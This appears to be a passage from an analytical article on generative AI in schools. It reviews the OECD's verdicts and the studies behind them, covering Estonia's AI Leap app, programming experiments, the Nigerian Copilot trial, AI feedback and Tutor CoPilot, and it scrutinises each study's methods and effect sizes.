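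Later feedback was poor. Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's November report on AI in education that also draws on AI Leap's first-year report, gives the app a satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 and a net promoter score of −27.5. A net promoter score is the percentage of people who would strongly recommend a product (9 or 10 out of 10) minus the percentage who give it 6 or less. Only 182 people rated the app, and they may not be typical. Among them, critics outnumbered enthusiasts by 50. The rating also doesn't show that the app teaches badly, since students could dislike it because it makes them work.

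Teachers were keener on AI for their own work. Of 828 who answered a survey, 794 had used it in their jobs, and the 723 who estimated the time saved reported an average of 1.8 hours a week. These self-reported savings concern preparation and other tasks more than what students learn.

OpenAI's *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, which introduced the November report, argues that teachers become more important as AI becomes more capable. According to Park, the report warns governments that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse. This is good advice, and OpenAI is itself a supplier. By that standard, the first year of AI Leap produced no results on learning.

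Even if the app helped its users, it might have little effect on the national average. If one student in five regularly used it instead of a plain chatbot, and each avoided the full loss of 0.19 standard deviations found in the Turkish study, the average benefit across all students would be about 0.04 standard deviations. The real figure could be lower, because students who choose a questioning tutor may already have been asking ordinary chatbots for explanations.

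Ethicists and other specialists at the University of Tartu identified 12 risks in an analysis for the foundation that runs the programme, carried out from January to June 2026. According to AI Leap's summary, the app might fail to support the goals of Estonian education, make assessment less reliable or weaken the relationship between teachers and students. The specialists recommended judging the app by whether it supports deep learning and students' wider development.

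Researchers from Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomised trial that could supply some of that evidence, according to Apolitical. Eurydice, the European Union's education information network, reported that Estonia was already expanding the programme across general and vocational education by November 2026. Once nearly every student has the app, it will be harder to find a comparison group that has never used it.

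## Uses the OECD treated as harmful and as helpful

Estonia's app builds restraint into the tool. A teacher can get some of the same restraint from an ordinary chatbot by deciding what students may ask it and what they must do themselves, and the OECD accepted such uses. It never published a list of good and bad ones, but its comments on individual studies add up to something like this:

| What the student does | What the AI does | Who does the thinking | OECD's verdict | Evidence |
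|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the solution to an exercise | Solves it | The AI | Harmful | Lower exam scores in Turkey; no overall effect in two programming experiments |
| Pastes in suggestions unchecked | Rewrites or corrects | The AI, including the checking | Harmful | Recordings of students revising essays |
| Turns to AI before trying alone | Supplies the first draft | The AI at first | Harmful | A very small, disputed essay experiment |
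| Practises with prompts from a teacher | Explains, questions and corrects | The student, with a partner | Helpful | Trial in nine Nigerian schools |
| Writes a story from an AI idea | Suggests a plot | Shared | Helpful, but stories become alike | Online experiment that did not measure learning |
| Prepares a debate speech in a group | Supplies facts and counterarguments | Shared | Helpful | Comparison with search engines in Indonesia |
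| Teaches an AI "pupil" | Plays a learner | The student | Helpful | Comparison with studying alone |
| Revises work after AI feedback | Comments on it | Shared | Helpful if a teacher vets the comments | Learning gains similar to those from human feedback |

The OECD treated the chatbots in the first seven rows as general-purpose, so the type of tool can't explain why its verdicts differ. The verdicts match the third column much more closely. In a blog post, the OECD wrote that using general-purpose tools "pedagogically can work".

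The third column is hard to fill in because it depends on what the student is supposed to learn. For example, inventing a plot is a small part of a grammar exercise but may be the whole purpose of a creative writing lesson.

### Replacing the work or adding to it

In the Turkish trial, students with the standard chatbot mostly asked for answers, but the researchers did not set out to compare kinds of request. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) did so in *AI Meets the Classroom*, distinguishing students who replaced their own work by asking a chatbot for solutions from those who added to their work by asking for explanations.

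The researchers ran two laboratory experiments in Germany with students learning the programming language Python, which most had never used. Each student took a test of 20 questions, spent 45 minutes on a course with 24 exercises, and then took a second test of 20 similar questions. About half, chosen at random, could ask ChatGPT anything during the course, but nobody could use it in the tests. The researchers paid one euro for each correct answer in the final test, which gave students a reason to learn and not just finish the exercises. The OECD calls the chatbot a "ChatGPT-based tutor", but it was ordinary ChatGPT without restrictions.

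During the first experiment, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting, so students had to retype any question into ChatGPT and any code they wanted to use from it. This led them to repeat the experiment three weeks later with copying allowed.

| | Exercises solved during the course | Gain from first test to second |
|---|---|---|
| Copying blocked, no chatbot | 15.1 | 4.8 |
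| Copying blocked, chatbot | 16.3 | 5.4 |
| Copying allowed, no chatbot | 14.3 | 4.2 |
| Copying allowed, chatbot | 18.0 | 5.0 |

The chatbot made no significant difference to learning in either experiment. When copying was allowed, students with the chatbot completed many more exercises than those who worked alone, but their test scores improved only slightly more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

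Students sent an average of 7.7 messages when they could copy, compared with 4.5 when they couldn't. Nearly all the additional messages asked for solutions, while requests for explanations stayed about the same. When copying was possible, students made 42% of their solution requests without having tried the exercise. The slight inconvenience of not being able to copy was apparently enough to make many of them do more of the work, and preventing copying costs less than building a new tutor.

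To find out what the two kinds of request did for learning, Lehmann and colleagues fitted an equation to the final test scores of the students who had the chatbot:

$$\text{final score} = a - 0.31\,S + 0.25\,E + 0.74\,X + \text{other terms}$$

*S* is the number of solutions a student asked for, *E* the number of explanations and *X* the number of exercises completed. The other terms include the score on the first test and the student's grades. According to this estimate, a student who asked for ten solutions would get about three fewer questions right than one who asked for none but completed the same number of exercises. The researchers concluded that asking for solutions lets students cover more topics but reduces their understanding of each one, and that asking for explanations improves understanding.

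The OECD repeats that conclusion, but it is less secure than the experiments' main result because holding the number of exercises constant makes the comparison unfair. If two students each complete 18 exercises, one alone and one with ten solutions from ChatGPT, the one who worked alone is probably the better programmer and would likely score higher anyway. The first test only partly corrects for this. When the researchers left *X* out of the equation, the link with solutions shrank to −0.20 and was only marginally significant, and the link with explanations disappeared.

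The results also differed by what students already knew. The chatbot raised final scores by about 2.6 questions among students who scored above the median on the first test, and made almost no difference among the rest. The gap between the two groups widened because the better-prepared students gained. Lehmann and colleagues' claim that the chatbot harmed students with less prior knowledge is true only of their measure of understanding, which has the weakness just described.

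Students with the chatbot also rated their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than their actual progress would explain. The Turkish students made a similar mistake about their exam performance.

The paper's third study followed 113 students on two graduate programming courses in the Netherlands in spring 2023. Lehmann and colleagues couldn't see who had used ChatGPT for homework, so they had ChatGPT answer every question 50 times and measured how similar each student's code was to the closest answer. They used ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment, since an outage cut off whichever students happened to be working at the time. They estimated that each solution identical to ChatGPT's lowered a student's grades on later questions by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1.

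The direction of that result is plausible, but the effect seems too large. Ten such solutions would lower a student's grade by 0.6, when the average grade was 0.95. The later questions were also homework, so students could have used ChatGPT again, and their grades are a poor substitute for results from an unaided exam.

The three studies support the OECD's objection to students asking chatbots for solutions, though less firmly than the OECD's summary suggests. Their results are consistent with the trial at Middlebury College, where students who asked mainly for explanations still had their gains a week later. In both the three studies and the trial, the students chose what to ask.

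### Checking, and trying first

The OECD bases its objection to accepting unchecked answers on the essay-revision experiments, in which some students put a chatbot's advice straight into their text. Even when the advice is right, a student who pastes it in skips the reasoning needed to check it.

The OECD also concluded that students need to think for themselves before they turn to AI. It based this on the disputed brain-recording experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, but research on productive failure supports the conclusion better. In that research, students who first struggle with a problem often learn more from the explanation that follows.

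*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) tested whether it matters when students get access to a chatbot. In the study, 105 university students in Barcelona read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered multiple-choice questions on each. One group could use a chatbot throughout, and another could not use it at all. For the third group, a program controlled whether and when the chatbot unlocked during each text.

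The researchers trained the program on simulated students, using a version of the learner model found in tutoring systems. They rewarded it when a simulated student finished, and rewarded it further if it unlocked the chatbot after the student had struggled. They penalized it for unlocking the chatbot too early or letting the task go on too long. After the reading, the real students played a drawing game to clear their short-term memory, then took a test without AI.

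| | Always available | Timed | Never available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score (of 8) | 4.0 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Correct judgements of own answers (of 8) | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Requests to the chatbot | 11.3 | 2.5 | 0 |

Students with timed access did significantly better than those with unrestricted access, with an effect size of 0.59, and judged their own answers more accurately. They did no better than students who never had the chatbot. The paper's abstract also describes timed access as better than no access, but that claim is based on students making fewer mistakes and working faster while reading, and neither difference held up once the researchers took gender into account.

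The experiment also cannot separate the effect of good timing from that of less use. In the timed group, 43% of students never used the chatbot, and the others used it sparingly. A program that unlocked it just as rarely, but at random moments, might have worked as well. The researchers had also strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever they could, so the unrestricted group may have relied on it more than students normally would. Finally, they assigned each of the nine sessions as a whole to a condition, so one session with unusually keen or tired students could have affected the result.

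The experiment suggests that unrestricted chatbot access is a bad default when students are supposed to be reading. It gives teachers little reason to time access if keeping the chatbot closed works as well. Rotter and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that compared early, late, continuous and no access during a critical-thinking task. In that experiment, the best choice depended on how much time people had.

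### Copilot with a teacher in the room

The OECD's main example of an ordinary chatbot used well comes from Benin City, Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school English programme in nine public secondary schools in June and July 2024. The students, aged about 15, used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4.

The programme had twelve 90-minute sessions, each on a topic from the national curriculum. Students worked in pairs, sharing a computer. The teacher began by giving them a prompt to type in, which instructed Copilot to act as a tutor, adapt to the students' level, use examples with familiar names and customs, and not simply hand over answers. The pairs could then ask what they liked while the teacher walked round to keep them on task. At the end, the class discussed what they had learned and what had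 gone wrong. The first session included a warning about errors, bias and relying too much on the tool.

The researchers used a lottery to assign places among 1,328 students who wanted to take part. Those who won a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who did not. The OECD reports this figure, but the test also covered AI and digital skills, which the programme was almost certain to improve. The effect on English alone was 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile.

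The ordinary end-of-year English exam is better evidence because the schools set it and it covered the whole year's material, whereas a test written to match the programme's lessons would have favoured its students. Students from the programme still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the exam.

However, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot. Students not picked in the draw had no extra lessons, while the others had up to 18 extra hours of English, with a teacher present and a partner to talk to. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the added teaching explains the result, because studies of tutoring usually find little benefit unless the groups are small. They suggest that a future trial include a group taught without technology, which would show how much the chatbot contributed.

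It is risky to credit the teacher's prompts with the difference between the Nigerian gain and the Turkish loss, because both groups in Turkey practised for the same amount of time, while in Nigeria one group practised and the other went home.

Only 64% of the students who won a place and 50% of those who lost also took the final test. To check how much these absences could matter, the researchers dropped either the best or the worst scorers from the programme group until the two rates matched, and the effect stayed positive both times. The effect depended more on one school, which had supplied a third of the programme's students. Without that school, the effect on the whole test fell to 0.16 and was significant only at the 10% level. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the code behind *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank and reproduced every result, which rules out calculation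 errors but not these design weaknesses.

Students at every level gained, but those with better earlier marks and those from better-off families gained more. For some of the poorest, the programme was one of their first chances to use a computer. Girls seemed to benefit more than boys, though the researchers warn that a single girls' school with low starting scores may explain this.

De Simone and colleagues are less cautious about a longer programme. They estimate that a full school year would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, assuming each session would help as much as the last. The upper figure would take an average student to about the 99th percentile. No ordinary school programme comes close to that, and a linear trend based on six weeks of attendance is a poor way to predict the effect of the remaining thirty weeks.

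### Ideas from AI, writing by people

To show a benefit without offloading, the OECD used an experiment on short stories from Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. A third wrote without help. The others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, either once or up to five times, and then wrote the story themselves. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing how the writers had worked.

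Raters scored stories 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness when the writers could get up to five ideas from AI than when they had no AI. The researchers defined usefulness as how well a story suited its readers and how likely it was to become a published book. Access to a single AI idea raised the scores less. Writers did not rate their own stories more highly when they had AI ideas.

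People who had done badly on a short creativity test gained the most, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. When the low scorers had up to five ideas to draw on, raters judged their stories nearly 11% more novel and up to 27% better written.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser converted each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close it was to the average of the others in its group. Access to AI ideas brought stories closer together by about a tenth of the whole range found among unaided writers. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI but readers as a group get less variety. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind*, a later review of research on creativity, also treats the gain for individuals and the loss of variety as separate effects of the same tool.

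The larger limitation for schools is that Doshi and Hauser measured stories, not learning, and didn't ask anyone to come up with a second story alone. Participants did their own writing, but those who used GPT-4 let it do the first step of coming up with an idea, and their stories stayed closer to its suggestions. The OECD's approval of this use also seems to conflict with the advice to think before turning to AI, because here the AI came first. They are compatible if the lesson is about writing a good sentence, but not if it is about having an idea.

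Weaker writers improved most when raters judged work they had produced with AI, but stronger students improved most in Nigeria and in the programming experiments, where researchers tested them without it. Weaker students have more to gain from having AI do part of the work, while stronger students are better able to learn from its explanations. Teachers who see the weakest students' assignments improve could therefore believe that AI is helping them catch up with stronger students, even though the gap is widening.

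### Debate partners and AI pupils

In Indonesia, Darmawansah and colleagues compared groups of students who used ChatGPT with groups who used search engines to prepare argumentative speeches in English. According to the OECD, both followed a script for working together, and the ChatGPT groups had some training in writing prompts. The ChatGPT groups learned more about argumentation. They backed their claims with more facts and used the counterarguments ChatGPT supplied, though how well this worked depended on their English and on what they asked it. They also reported more critical thinking, but these self-reports could partly reflect enthusiasm for the tool.

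Students can also do the thinking themselves by teaching an AI that plays the learner. A student who has to explain a programming loop to a confused AI pupil soon notices what the explanation is missing. The OECD cites a computer science experiment in which students who taught a language model gained more knowledge than those who studied alone. Teaching a classmate might have worked just as well, since explaining something helps people learn it whoever is listening. The practical advantage of an AI pupil is that it is always available and can always play a beginner, provided its instructions stop it from giving the answer.

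### Feedback that works but lacks credibility

AI feedback is harder to classify as harmful or helpful. In their chapter for the OECD, Gašević and Yan cite Kaliisa and colleagues' meta-analysis of 41 studies, which found no significant difference in learning gains between AI and human feedback, although students found human feedback more credible and meaningful. The analysis covered all kinds of AI, not only chatbots.

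AI feedback can look better than a tutor's. Dai and colleagues compared feedback from GPT-4 and human tutors on university students' written work. GPT-4's feedback included advice on how to approach the task in more than 97% of cases, compared with about 80% for the tutors. Feedback helped students monitor their own learning in only 17% of cases for GPT-4 and 11% for the tutors. The two sets of feedback also frequently differed on what was good and bad in a piece of work, so a student could have revised the same essay quite differently depending on which feedback they received.

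Gains that are equal on average can still differ in individual courses. In a Java programming course studied by Er and colleagues, students who received feedback from an instructor found it more useful and improved their laboratory scores more than students who received AI feedback.

Some of the distrust comes from knowing that AI wrote the feedback. Nazaretsky and colleagues found that students preferred AI feedback when they didn't know its source, but trusted human feedback more once they did. The OECD recommends that AI draft comments for teachers to check and improve, partly because students are more likely to act on feedback that a teacher has endorsed. This works only if teachers read the drafts, since approving them unread gives students more reason to trust comments that nobody has checked.

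A little distrust may even be useful. The general complaint about chatbots is that students accept what they are told, whereas a student who doubts a comment has a reason to check it against the essay. But students who doubt a comment and then ignore it lose out. Jin and colleagues found that students who were poor at interpreting and using feedback hardly engaged with an AI feedback tool.

### Teachers who offload

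The OECD applied the same reasoning to teachers. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal warned that teachers who hand over too much of their work to AI may stop developing professionally and weaken their relationships with students. In the OECD's 2024 survey of lower secondary teachers, 68% of those who used AI used it to learn about and summarise the topics they teach, and 64% to generate lesson plans. Both uses can save a good teacher time, but planning a lesson also helps an inexperienced teacher work out where a class will get stuck.

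The best evidence that generative AI saves teachers time comes from a randomised trial by Roy and colleagues, with 259 teachers in 68 secondary schools in England. According to the OECD, teachers who received guidance on using generative AI spent 31% less time planning lessons and resources, a drop from 81.5 minutes a week to 56.2, and the quality of their plans did not suffer. This is a clear gain in task performance, but to find out whether the teachers had lost any skill, researchers would have to ask them to plan lessons without AI some months later, or watch how they coped when a class had a misunderstanding that the plan did not cover.

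Other teachers doubt that AI saves them much time. Selwyn and colleagues interviewed teachers in Sweden and Australia, who described doing a good deal of work to review and repair what AI had produced. Interviews don't measure time reliably, but they can reveal work that click logs leave out. If teachers exercise judgement in that repair work, it also keeps their skills in use.

With Tutor CoPilot, the tutor makes this judgement. When a pupil makes a mistake during an online chat, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, then choose one, edit one, or ask for a different teaching strategy. The pupil never sees the tool. The OECD says that the tool's developers fine-tuned GPT-4, but Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) write in *Tutor CoPilot* that they instead recorded experienced teachers thinking aloud about pupils' mistakes and turned the reasoning into instructions for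 the model.

Researchers tested the tool in maths tutoring for pupils aged roughly 8 to 12 in a southern US school district. The OECD gives the original numbers of 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, but the analysis covered 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils. The researchers randomly chose which tutors had the tool. Those tutors' pupils passed the short end-of-session test 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the other tutors' pupils.

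The OECD's report contradicts itself about which tutors' pupils gained most. Its overview lists gains of 9% for less experienced tutors and 7% for lower-rated ones, while Gašević and Yan's chapter correctly attributes the 9-point gain to lower-rated tutors. Wang and colleagues found that pass rates rose from 56% to 65% among pupils of lower-rated tutors, and from 61% to 68% among pupils of less experienced ones. The overview swapped the two figures and called them percentages instead of percentage points. The tool made little difference for the best tutors.

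Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their reasoning and less often offered vague praise such as "Good job". The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. Wang and colleagues had originally planned to judge it by pupils' end-of-year mathematics scores, which did not improve significantly. Pupils changed tutors between sessions and had some with the tool and some without, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The researchers roughly estimated that a full year of use might add 0.024 standard deviations, which is tiny.

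The experiment also doesn't show whether the tutors picked up better habits from the suggestions or came to depend on them. Taking the tool away from half the tutors and comparing the two groups' messages over the next month would help to answer that. Wang and colleagues say they want to find out how well tutors keep what they learn.

### Skills first, chatbots last

The OECD recommended that students work first without AI, then with educational tools, and finally with general-purpose chatbots. It gave no ages or school years for this order, so a ministry could read it as applying across a child's schooling or within a single topic. According to the overview, which is less strict, schools could use generative AI at any stage if the tool is well designed or its use has a sound teaching purpose.

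Some evidence indirectly supports putting basic skills first. Better-prepared students gained more from a chatbot in both the programming experiments and the Nigerian trial. But nobody has followed students through different sequences for several years. Rotter and colleagues tested something similar, though only within one hour of reading.

The most practical objection to saving general-purpose chatbots for last is that students already use them at home. In the Swiss survey, 54% of students in general upper secondary education used generative AI at home at least once a week. A school that waits will be introducing chatbots to students who have used them for years without guidance. Some teachers already tell students to use them. In the seven-country European survey, 48% of students had used ChatGPT, almost half of them on a teacher's instructions.

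Schools can respond by changing the work they set. The OECD describes a computer science course that Kosar and colleagues redesigned so that a chatbot could not complete the homework directly. Students had to defend their code aloud in the laboratory and take the mid-term exam with pen and paper. Students with and without access to AI then learned about equally well. But oral defences take a lot of teachers' time, and chatbot-proof homework is easier to write for a university programming course than for ten-year-olds learning fractions.

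If schools wait to introduce chatbots, children with well-informed parents may learn at home how to question one, while others learn only how to copy from it. Poorer schools may also be unable to afford educational tools, whereas most general-purpose chatbots have a free version. The Nigerian programme, which used a general-purpose chatbot for that reason, cost about $48 per pupil, including materials and training. A strict requirement to use educational tools before general-purpose ones would have prevented it. But the programme also helped better-off students more, so early access doesn't guarantee fairness.

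A third objection is that students need AI literacy and can't acquire it without practice. AI literacy means understanding how these tools work, where they fail and how to use them well. The OECD partly agrees, noting that the successful uses of general-purpose chatbots included some training in AI literacy. The Flemish Community of Belgium already includes prompt writing in its attainment targets.

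However, practice alone may teach the wrong habits. In the programming experiments, frequent users of chatbots asked for more solutions. Rotter and colleagues cite research by Fernandes and colleagues in which people with high AI literacy were worse at judging their own performance when they worked with AI. Familiarity can make people confident without making them careful, which is an argument for teaching AI literacy in lessons rather than assuming that students will pick it up.

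According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026), the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. New York's policy is closer to the OECD's sequence, because it keeps the tools from younger pupils but doesn't ban them in high school. The Los Angeles moratorium applies the same rule to a child learning to read and a 17-year-old a few months from work or university. Neither district can do much to stop students from pasting homework into a chatbot at home, where no teacher will ask for an explanation instead.
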